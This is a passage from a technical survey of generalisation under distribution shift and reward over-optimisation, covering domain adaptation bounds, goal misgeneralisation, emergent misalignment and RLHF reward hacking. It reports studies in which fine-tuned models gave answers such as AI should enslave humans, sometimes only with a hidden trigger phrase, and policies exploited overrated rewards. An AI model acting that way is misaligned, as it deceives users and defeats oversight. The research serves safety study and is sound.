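The simplest assumption is that no input is more than C times as likely in deployment as in training. If the right answer to each input also stays the same, and the loss is never negative, then

R_dep(h) = sum of p_dep(x) L(h, x) ≤ sum of C p_train(x) L(h, x) = C × R_train(h).

If the error rate on the training distribution is 0.0001 and C = 1,000, the error rate in deployment is therefore at most 0.1. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists a limit on this ratio among the field's common assumptions.

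The bound is exact only if all the errors fall on inputs that become C times as common. In the earlier driving example, training chose model A even though it did badly on hazards, because hazards made up only 0.1% of the data. If hazards make up 10% of cases in deployment, C is 100 and the bound on model A's loss is about 10, which is vacuous. Model A's actual loss rises only to 0.14, but model B, which training rejected, now has a lower loss of 0.10.

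For text, C can be very large even when the probability of each token changes only slightly. If each token in a 1,000-token prompt is 1% more likely in deployment, given the tokens before it, the whole prompt is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, times as likely. If deployment includes any input that had zero probability in training, no finite C exists.

### A bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for yes-or-no classification that does not need a finite C or a fixed labelling rule. For every model h in the class,

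R_dep(h) ≤ R_train(h) + D + λ.

The first term is the model's error rate on the training distribution. The second term, D, measures how much the training and deployment inputs differ. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between the fraction of training inputs on which the two models disagree and the fraction of deployment inputs on which they disagree. The third term, λ, is the lowest sum of training and deployment error that any single model in the class achieves.

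To prove the bound, let g be the model that achieves λ. In deployment, h's error rate is at most g's error rate plus the rate at which h and g disagree. This disagreement rate is at most D higher in deployment than in training. In training, h and g can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most R_train(h) + R_train(g) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

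The bound is as tight as possible in the chest X-ray example, where the trained classifier relied mostly on the hospital. Suppose the hospital feature and the sign of the disease always agreed in training but disagree for 5% of patients in deployment, and the sign is always right. A classifier that uses only the sign makes no errors in either setting, so λ = 0. It agrees with a hospital-only classifier on every training image and disagrees on 5% of deployment images, so D = 0.05. The bound on the trained classifier's error rate is therefore 5%, which equals its actual error rate.

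Developers can estimate D without labels from deployment, but the estimate needs a lot of data when the class has a high VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, Ben-David and colleagues' allowance for sampling error is about 0.68 with a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution, and 0.08 with a hundred million. Even if developers knew D exactly, the bound would be vacuous for a class containing two models that agree on every training input and disagree on every deployment input, because D would be 1. Large neural networks that can fit arbitrary labels come close to this whenever training and deployment inputs do not overlap.

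No amount of unlabelled data can determine λ. Two possible deployments can have the same training data and the same unlabelled inputs but opposite right answers. A model that is wrong on 10% of inputs in the first is then wrong on 90% in the second. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* calls λ nonestimable for this reason, and notes that measuring it usually takes at least some labels from deployment. A developer with those labels can measure the trained model's deployment error directly, which is simpler than estimating λ.

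### Why neither term can be dropped

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a general guarantee requires both a small D and a small λ. The first theorem assumes that λ is below any chosen tolerance and that the labelling rule is the same in training and deployment. It shows that there is a pair of input distributions for which every learning algorithm, under some labelling rule, has a deployment error of at least one half with probability at least one half. This is true however many labelled training inputs and unlabelled deployment inputs the algorithm receives. A second theorem proves the same with D small instead of λ. Both theorems require mild conditions on the class.

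The survey illustrates the second theorem with points on a line. Training inputs lie at odd multiples of a small step and all have the label 0, while deployment inputs lie at even multiples and all have the label 1. The labelling rule is technically the same in both settings, since no input occurs in both. Each model outputs 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. As the step shrinks, such models can barely distinguish the two sets of points, so D approaches zero. But λ approaches 1, and a model that is perfect in training is wrong on almost every deployment input.

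One popular remedy gives more weight to training examples that resemble deployment inputs. Ben David and colleagues found that this can greatly improve the result on one task and ruin it on another that looks identical to the learner. For instance, let training inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and the label 1 elsewhere. The best threshold is 0.7, with an error rate of 10%. All deployment inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. If their label is 1, as in training, the unweighted model gets all of them wrong, and reweighting moves the threshold to 1 and gets all of them right. If their label has changed to 0, the unweighted model is always right and the reweighted one is always wrong. (The survey gives the label in this second case as 1, but its own error figures require 0.)

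Another remedy is to train the model's internal features so that training and deployment inputs look alike, which lowers D as measured on those features. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a lower bound on the joint error for methods of this kind. Suppose the label proportions change, with 50% of patients sick in training and 10% in deployment, but the features have the same distribution in both. Any classifier that uses those features then diagnoses the same fraction p of patients as sick in both. Its error is at least |0.5 − p| in training and |0.1 − p| in deployment. These add up to at least 0.4 for any p, so making D zero has forced λ up to 0.4 or more.

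### How much data from deployment helps

A single label from deployment can be more useful than trillions of unlabelled inputs. Suppose the right answer is 1 for half of all possible inputs and 0 for the other half. Training inputs are spread evenly over both halves, deployment inputs come from only one, and the class contains two models, "always 1" and "always 0". One of them is perfect in deployment, C is 2 and D is 0. Each model has a training error of 0.5 and λ is also 0.5, so the three-term bound is 1. One label from deployment would show which half is in use. Without any, a learner can find this out only when the same input turns up in both the training and deployment samples.

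Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the number of examples needed in this setting grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, achieving an error of at most 10% with 90% confidence takes at least 870 trillion examples, whereas one labelled example from deployment would be enough. They also describe settings in which unlabelled deployment inputs provably help. These inputs can make up most of the large total, so the labelled sample can stay at its usual size.

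A few labels are not enough for a richer class. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, consider a diagnostic tool that learns from patients at k well-funded hospitals and then serves a rural population that supplied no data. An absolute guarantee is impossible if the k hospitals have identical patient populations that differ markedly from the rural one, so they prove a relative guarantee. They take every model in the class whose error is below a threshold at all k hospitals, and require the learned model to do about as well on the rural population as the worst of these. The learned model therefore does well if the hospitals are informative enough that all of these models do well, but otherwise the guarantee is vacuous.

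For a class of VC dimension d, this takes a number of labelled examples proportional to k × d in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the comparison set also includes models that fail at up to a fraction γ of the hospitals, 1/γ replaces k. With k = 1,000 hospitals and γ = 1%, this cuts the data requirement by a factor of ten but weakens the guarantee, since the worst model in a larger set may be worse. A labelled sample from the new population does not reduce the worst-case requirement until it is nearly large enough to train a model by itself. With d = 1,000 and a tolerated excess error of 0.05, that takes on the order of 400,000 examples.

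Checking a finished model takes much less data, and 10,000 labelled cases from the rural population would give a precise estimate of its error rate. But to judge safety, developers usually need that estimate before deployment, when they may not have a representative sample.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Models from a single training procedure can also respond differently to the same shift. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable.

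D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet dataset. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. According to *Facing Failure to Generalize*, a summary of the work, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.001 on the ordinary test images but 0.024 on corrupted images that people could still recognise. A copy's score on one set did not correlate with its score on the other, so picking the copy with the best ordinary test score would not have picked a robust one.

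These image networks are old, and random corruption is only one type of shift. A developer who expected blurred or noisy images could have tested for them. The experiment matters more for shifts nobody has anticipated, because it shows that a model's behaviour under a shift can depend on chance even when its test score is high. The three-term bound allows for this because it gives two models with the same training error the same upper limit, which can be far above the actual error of either.

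### Capable agents with the wrong goal

A shift can make a model incompetent, as when a car's vision system fails in snow. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022), gives the standard example. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the full reward. When the coin was placed randomly in testing, agents still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small percentage of training levels made the failure much less common.

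Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) turned this into a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In one of their examples, the true goal is for a mouse to reach the cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal is for it to reach the top-left corner, where the cheese usually is. A maze is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal loses more than a fixed amount of true reward there. Distinguishing mazes make up a fraction α of training mazes and a larger fraction β of deployment mazes.

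Standard training aims to maximise average reward, but in practice it only gets within some tolerance ε of the maximum. The theorem is that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, a policy within this tolerance can pursue the proxy goal perfectly in deployment. A policy that always heads for the corner loses nothing in ordinary mazes and at most 1 in each distinguishing maze. Distinguishing mazes make up a fraction α of training, so its average loss there is at most α. With α = ε = 1%, this policy is within the tolerance. If 90% of deployment mazes are distinguishing and it loses more than 0.8 in each, its average loss in deployment is more than 0.72.

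This agrees with the first transfer bound. Distinguishing mazes are 90 times as common in deployment, so if nothing else becomes more than 90 times as likely, a loss of 0.01 in training can grow to 0.9. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.05 in deployment, training would have to come within about 0.0006 of the maximum. The theorem proves only that goal misgeneralisation is possible. Whether training finds the corner policy or the cheese policy depends on its implicit bias.

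Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for minimax regret instead. Regret is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy for the same maze. An adversary chooses the mazes where the current policy has the highest regret, and the policy is trained to make that highest regret as low as possible. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary supplies more of them, even if they are very rare in the original data.

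The guarantee follows almost directly from the definition. If the agent can see the whole maze, some policy acts optimally in every maze and so has zero regret. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has regret of at most ε under any distribution of mazes, including the one in deployment. The bound gets worse in proportion to any weakness in the adversary. If the agent cannot see the whole maze, the bound must also include regret that no fixed policy could avoid.

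Using regret instead of reward matters because an adversary that minimised reward could keep choosing mazes where the cheese is out of reach. Every policy earns zero reward in these mazes, so the agent would learn nothing from them. Their regret is also zero, so a regret-maximising adversary has no reason to choose them.

In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' grid-world experiments, training on randomly sampled levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Current regret-based methods were more robust, and the more advanced ones failed less often, but these methods did not always find a minimax policy. The theorem also assumes that developers can generate the distinguishing situations and that the reward is correct in them. Both are easy for a maze, but for a chatbot the distinguishing situations may be ones that nobody has thought of, or ones in which human judges reward the wrong answer. If no distinguishing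 situation is available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as using an agent that recognises unfamiliar situations and asks an expert.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The transfer bounds all measure how far apart the inputs are. Recent experiments on language models suggest that this distance is a poor guide to what fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) will change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model almost never did.

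A control experiment suggests that the insecure code alone does not explain the result. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the assistant's code was equally insecure, but the broad misalignment did not appear. A small change to the training requests had a large effect on answers to questions unlike those in training. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. It also gave misaligned answers only with the trigger, so tests without it would have missed them.

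In follow-up work, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) found the same pattern in much smaller models, some with as few as half a billion parameters, when they trained them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice on extreme sports. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a model feature associated with a toxic persona strongly influenced the behaviour, and that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could reverse the misalignment.

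These results don't contradict the transfer bounds. Coding requests and questions about the future of humanity are so different that D is close to 1, so the bound allows any behaviour. But it gives no reason to expect a change, and a developer might have assumed that training on code would leave unrelated answers alone. The persona result suggests that behaviour transfers between inputs that share internal features, even when the inputs have little else in common. A general tendency to harm users may also be a simpler solution than one limited to code, which would fit the simplicity account of training, but nobody has proved that this is the cause. A related open problem on AISI's list is how fast models forget safety constraints during continued fine-tuning, and whether theory can put an upper limit on that rate. AISI knows of no prior work on it.

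### Models that change their own data

So far the deployment distribution has been fixed, even if unknown. In performative shift, deploying the model changes that distribution. For example, a navigation app that predicts a delay sends drivers to other roads, which shortens the delay. *Performative Prediction* (Juan Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when developers respond by repeatedly retraining on the latest data. It calls a model performatively stable if the model minimises the loss on the data its deployment produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged.

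The main theorem of "Performative Prediction" assumes that the data distribution moves by at most ε, called the sensitivity, when the model's parameters change by one unit. It also assumes that the loss curves upwards with strength at least γ as the parameters vary, and that its gradient changes by at most β per unit change in the data or the parameters. If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

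For a forecast with squared loss, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges whenever ε is below 1. Suppose an app predicts θ minutes for a road and the actual average is then 60 − 0.5θ. Starting from a prediction of 60, retraining gives 30, 45, 37.5 and so on, and settles at 40. If drivers react more strongly and the actual average is 100 − 1.5θ, a prediction of 40 is still stable, but retraining no longer converges to it. Starting from 42, retraining gives 37, 44.5 and 33.25, each further from 40 than the last.

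The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Stability is also a weak property, because it concerns only the proxy objective. Suppose a video service recommends a genre more often when it expects people to watch more of it, so that a prediction of θ hours a week leads to 1 + 0.9θ hours of viewing. Repeated retraining converges to a prediction of 10 hours, which is perfectly accurate. Without the recommendations, people would have watched one hour. Whether they are better off watching ten depends on U, which the loss does not measure.

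Reinforcement learning has a similar feedback loop during training. As the policy improves, the situations or answers it produces change, including those that a learned reward has to score. Training on this new data as it arrives can keep the shift small. But AISI points out that this online training bounds only the average regret, so a system can satisfy the bound and still make a single catastrophic error.

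## Optimising against a learned reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of two chatbot answers they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model to score answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The reward model's score, r̂, is the proxy reward. The true reward, r\*, is the score that people's judgements follow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a learned reward over a high-dimensional space may have abnormally high values in some direction, which a system could exploit. Researchers call such exploitation reward hacking or over-optimisation.

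### How developers train and use a reward model

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, set out the standard procedure. A starting model, called the reference policy π_ref, writes two answers, a and b, to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the person prefers a with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r\*(a) − r\*(b)))).

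If a's true reward is 2 points higher than b's, for example, people prefer a 88% of the time. Training then fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. When the person preferred a, the loss is again the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)), with the difference between the two scores, z = r̂(a) − r̂(b), as the margin.

Comparisons are a poor way to measure large differences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a is 10 points better than b, people choose b about once in 22,000 comparisons, so it takes a very large sample to tell a gap of 10 points from one of 20. The model also assumes that each answer has a single score, which may not be true if raters disagree.

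In the second stage, developers look for the policy π that maximises

average of r̂ under π − β × KL(π‖π_ref).

The KL penalty, with strength β, is meant to keep the chatbot close to the reference policy. The policy that maximises the learned reward minus this penalty gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r̂(y)/β). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inverts this formula to compute a reward from the chatbot's own probabilities. It fits that reward to the comparisons, so it needs no separate reward model.

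### A rare error and the best of N answers

A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest r̂. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and r̂ equals r\* except on one type of answer, which makes up one in 10,000 of the reference policy's answers. Its true reward is 0, but r̂ gives it 1, more than any other answer. The average error of r̂ is 0.0001. The probability of returning the bad type is 1 − 0.9999^N:

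| Answers sampled, N | Probability of returning the bad type |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The reward model is the same in every row, but its average error on the selected answers rises because selection favours answers the model overrates. The optimisation therefore causes a distribution shift. Best-of-N sampling can make an answer at most N times as likely, so the first transfer bound applies with C = N, and the average error on selected answers is at most N times the original average.

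Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. A sample of 1,000 answers from the reference policy contains none of the bad type about 90% of the time. But ten answers, each the highest-scoring of 10,000 samples, would almost certainly include one. Huang and colleagues (2024) note that collecting new feedback during training can reduce over-optimisation for this reason, although it is often too expensive. New feedback helps only if the raters recognise the bad answer, and correcting one error may leave another with the highest score.

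### Which training data are safe?

Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when a low error on the training data guarantees a good policy. They measure regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Given a tolerated average error ε and a regret limit L, a data distribution D is safe if every policy that is optimal for some reward model with average error at most ε under D has regret below L.

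Their first result is that D is safe for a small enough ε if it gives every possible output some probability. To see why for a single prompt, let d be the probability of the rarest answer, and let the true rewards range from 0 to 1. If the average error is at most ε, the errors on any two answers add up to at most ε/d. Choosing the answer with the highest r̂ instead of the best one therefore lowers the true reward by at most ε/d.

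The required ε is far too small to be practical for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible answers of 20 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10^(−94). Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 by this argument therefore requires an average error below 10^(−95). Fluri and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the rarest case in a similar way and show that it is tight up to a constant factor.

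For a fixed ε, many distributions are unsafe. Suppose some policy has regret of at least L, and the outputs it uses have total probability below ε under D. A reward model can be exactly right everywhere else and give these outputs the highest score. Its average error is still below ε, but the bad policy is optimal for that reward model. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. If the training data almost never include harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space, the reward model can rate those answers highly without noticeably increasing its error.

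Collecting more examples of one style of harmful answer does not help if there are enough other styles. Suppose there are more than 1/ε harmful policies, no two of which share outputs. The probabilities that D assigns to their sets of outputs cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one set has a probability below ε. With ε = 0.001, 1,001 distinct styles of harmful answer are enough to make every data distribution unsafe.

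With a penalty for leaving the reference policy, a small enough error still guarantees that optimisation improves on that policy, unless it is already the best under the penalty. The negative results also remain, including one for RLHF with a KL penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer once in a billion responses and the KL penalty has weight β = 0.1. If the reward model mistakenly scores that answer about 2.1 points above all others, this is enough to raise its probability to one half after optimisation. The mistake barely affects the reward model's loss, because only about two comparisons in a billion include that answer.

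These worst-case results prove that a bad reward model can have a low error, but they don't give the probability that training will find one. Fluri and colleagues also don't establish how many real failures have this cause. For optimisation without a penalty, they derive an exact test for safety, a set of linear inequalities that D must satisfy. Computing the inequalities requires the true reward, so developers cannot use the test on a real chatbot.

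### Two rewards that never conflict

Another approach is to look for a proxy reward that no policy change can raise while lowering the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such a pair of rewards unhackable. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score to cleaning the attic alone than to cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, but becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic then earns 1 point of both proxy and true reward, while cleaning the kitchen every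 time and the attic half the time earns less proxy reward (0.5) but more true reward (1.5).

The main theorem states that this always happens when all random policies are allowed, unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof is short for policies that can toss a coin at the start and stick to the result. If two rewards never conflict and neither is constant, some policy is best for both and another is worst for both. Each reward can then be rescaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose another policy scores 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward. Following the best policy half the time and the worst policy otherwise scores 0.5 on both, so the proxy ranks the other policy above this mixture and the true reward ranks it below. To avoid such conflicts, every policy must have the same rescaled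 score on both rewards, which means the rewards rank all policies identically.

The theorem covers any set that contains a policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities, so it still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic. However, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. A network with 16-bit weights can represent only finitely many policies, so this exception may formally apply to it. But this result shows only that such a proxy exists, and a reward model fitted to comparisons is unlikely to be one.

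Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and therefore unsafe to optimise, but their theorem does not show that optimising them is unsafe. Two rewards count as hackable even if the only policies they rank in opposite orders have true rewards that differ by a billionth, or would never be reached in training. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a weaker requirement that compares only two policies, the reference policy and the one that is optimal for the proxy. It proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable relative to these two. If optimisation raises this proxy above its starting value, the true reward does not end up lower than it started.

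### Coverage and the chi-squared penalty

More useful guarantees limit how far the policy moves from the data. Let ε² now be the mean squared error of r̂ on the reference policy's answers. A policy's coverage coefficient, C^π, is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the answers that π gives. It is 1 for the reference policy and grows as π concentrates on answers that were rare in the data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

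average error of r̂ under π ≤ √(C^π × ε²).

For example, if ε = 0.01 and C^π = 100, the average error is at most 0.1. The quantity C^π − 1 is the chi-squared divergence between π and π_ref, which some papers define with an extra factor of one half.

KL divergence does not limit this error nearly as well, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio. If an answer has become 10,000 times as likely, its new probability is multiplied by 10,000 in C^π but by only 9.2, the logarithm of 10,000, in the KL divergence. Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore replace or supplement the KL penalty with a chi-squared one. They describe this as pessimism, meaning that it discounts an answer's score more when the data contain less information about that answer. Optimisation can multiply an answer's probability by up to about e^(R_max/β) with a KL penalty, but only by up to about 1 + R_max/β with a chi-squared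 penalty, where R_max is the largest possible reward.

They illustrate the difference with an example that has four possible answers and 10,000 comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have a probability of one in 20,000. The fourth answer is worth 0 and makes up the rest. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the comparisons, in which case the data cannot show which of the two is good. The following table assumes that the reward model gets them the wrong way round. Losses are relative to always giving the safe answer.

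| β | KL: probability of overrated answer | KL: reward lost | Chi-squared: probability of overrated answer | Chi-squared: reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.135 | 0.01% | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.011 | 0.04% | 0.0002 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.344 | 0.06% | 0.0003 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.500 | 0.13% | 0.0007 |

A strong penalty of either kind keeps the policy too close to the reference, which gives bad answers half the time. Weakening the KL penalty helps at first, but then suddenly makes the overrated answer the most likely one. Huang and colleagues (2024) write that no value of β gives DPO a good trade-off here, but by their own formula a value near 0.1 works fairly well. They use a more elaborate construction to rule out every value.

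Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO to add the chi-squared penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss of true reward relative to a comparison policy π\* is at most a constant times

V_max e^(2R_max) × √(C^π\* ln(|Π|/δ) / n),

where n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of policies in the class and V_max limits the range of the rewards that the policies imply. Only the comparison policy has to be well covered by the data. Without pessimism, guarantees usually require good coverage of every policy the chatbot might learn.

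The theorem assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the class contains the best policy under the penalty. Developers must also set β using C^π\*, which they do not know; otherwise, C^π\* replaces its square root in the bound. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, ln |Π| is about 1.1 × 10^10. Even with R_max = 1, V_max = 2 and C^π\* = 10, the expression falls below 1 only with more than 24 trillion comparisons. The theorem is therefore more useful for choosing a penalty than for judging whether a particular chatbot is safe.

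In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues assume instead that the proxy and true rewards have a known correlation ρ under the reference policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages there. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an uncorrelated error. Under a new policy, the average of that error can rise to at most √χ², where χ² is the new policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. Rearranging gives

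true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

Suppose ρ = 0.9 and the proxy scores follow a normal distribution. Choosing the best of 16 answers raises the proxy by 1.77 standard deviations on average. χ² is about 7.3, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.66. For the best of 100, the proxy gain is 2.51 and χ² is about 49, so the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee any improvement. If the two rewards are jointly normal, the actual gain is still about 2.3. The bound is lower because it must also hold for much worse cases, including errors with heavy tails.

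### How many answers to sample

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ideas to best-of-N sampling. It first proves a limit on every method that uses only samples from the reference policy, their probabilities and their r̂ scores. For any coverage level C\* of at least 16 that is possible for the reference policy, there is a case in which the method loses at least ¼√(C\* × ε²) compared with some policy whose coverage coefficient is at most C\*. More computing power cannot remove this loss, because the missing information is about r\*.

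For best-of-N itself, they prove that once N is large enough, the loss is at most a constant times

R_max × C^π\* × ln(R_max/ε)/N + √(N × ε²).

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an overrated one. With R_max = 1, C^π\* = 10 and ε = 0.01, and leaving out the constant, the sum is 0.56 at N = 100, about 0.31 at N = 440 and 1.0 at N = 10,000.

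The second term is the right size in the worst case. In the earlier example, ε² is 0.0001, so the term is 0.1 at N = 100, although the bad type appears only 1% of the time. But a reward model that overrates one answer in 100 by 0.1 could have the same ε², and a batch of 100 samples would then include an overrated answer 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that even the best choice of N can leave a loss proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, so making ε 1,000 times smaller reduces this loss only by a factor of 100. Developers also don't usually know the N at which performance starts to fall, and it may differ between prompts.

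Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, uses the chi-squared penalty without retraining the model. It draws N answers and finds the cutoff λ at which the weight max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) averages 1. It then goes through a set of samples and accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no weight can exceed 11. In the one-in-10,000 example, the method would therefore return the bad type at most about 0.11% of the time, apart from sampling error, however many answers it drew.

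With the right β, the loss is at most a constant times √(C^π\* × ε²), which matches the general limit. In the example with C^π\* = 10, this is 0.03 before multiplying by the constant, about a tenth of the best-of-N figure. Once N is large enough, further samples do not weaken the guarantee. But the right β again depends on C^π\* and ε, so developers have to estimate both or find β by trial and error.

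### Measured over-optimisation

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022). Human judgements of so many answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its judgements. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score for best-of-N followed

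d × (a − b × d),

where a and b depended on the proxy model. For reinforcement learning, ln d replaced the d inside the brackets. Larger proxy models did better.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The KL divergence of best-of-N is about ln N − 1 for large N, so if the curve peaked at 100 samples, the gain would not be completely lost until about five million. Over-optimisation can be much more abrupt. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept improving. They also report that Pan and colleagues (2022) built proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. A smooth curve at low optimisation pressure is therefore weak evidence about what will happen at higher pressure.

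Huang and colleagues (2025) used tasks with known answers, so they could measure the true reward directly. The following results are for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of elementary school maths problems. Each is the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer from the same model.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
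| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The margins of error are about one point. With the weakest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers was worse than taking one at random. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N did about as well as the pessimistic method, even though the comparison used the best β for pessimism and a fixed N for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because every answer in these tasks is either right or wrong. The two coverage measures in their theory are then equal, and best-of-N with a suitable N is nearly optimal. They expect a larger difference between the methods when the quality of a proof matters as well as its final answer.

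This experiment used only small models from 2024 or earlier. It confirms that over-optimisation occurs outside artificial settings, but a maths problem with a checkable answer is an easy case. The results give little indication of how often a frontier model exploits its reward model on tasks where people cannot easily check the result.

### When the raters themselves are the proxy

So far, r\* has been whatever the raters' choices follow. If raters prefer long answers to informative ones, a perfect reward model will learn to prefer them too, and a chi-squared penalty can only limit the damage. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, consider developers who have a large amount of such feedback and a little from experts. Without any expert feedback, even unlimited proxy data lead at best to the proxy's own policy. They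 prove that proxy data reduce the amount of expert data needed under four conditions, which they illustrate with student doctors as the proxy:

- The students and the experts group patients in the same way. Two patients get the same advice from a student exactly when they get the same advice from an expert.
- Every pattern of advice an expert would give is one that the students give to some patient, even if to the wrong one.
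- A small number of coordinates is enough to describe all these patterns of advice.
- If the students treat two patients almost alike, the experts do not treat them very differently.

For example, a student may blame a recurring morning headache on stress when an expert would order a test for something more serious. If the student treats all patients with this complaint alike, and differently from other patients, the developers can learn the grouping from the students. They then need expert data only to learn a correction that maps each student recommendation to the right one. Zhu and colleagues state that the saving in expert data grows faster than exponentially with the dimension of the data.

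The first condition is the most demanding. If students gave the same advice for morning and evening headaches but experts did not, no correction to the students' advice could separate the two groups. Zhu and colleagues say the condition is plausible for trained students but not for crowd workers without medical knowledge. For a chatbot, it fails whenever raters cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive false one but experts can. Developers cannot verify the condition from proxy data alone, because it concerns distinctions that may appear only in the experts' answers.

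## Strong optimisation and Goodhart's law

A learned reward becomes less reliable as a policy moves away from the data used to learn that reward, though U may keep improving for a while. When optimisation becomes very strong, a proxy tends to stop tracking the intended objective, which is known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart stated a version of it for monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

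To study the law mathematically, theorists write each candidate's proxy score as

M = U + ξ,

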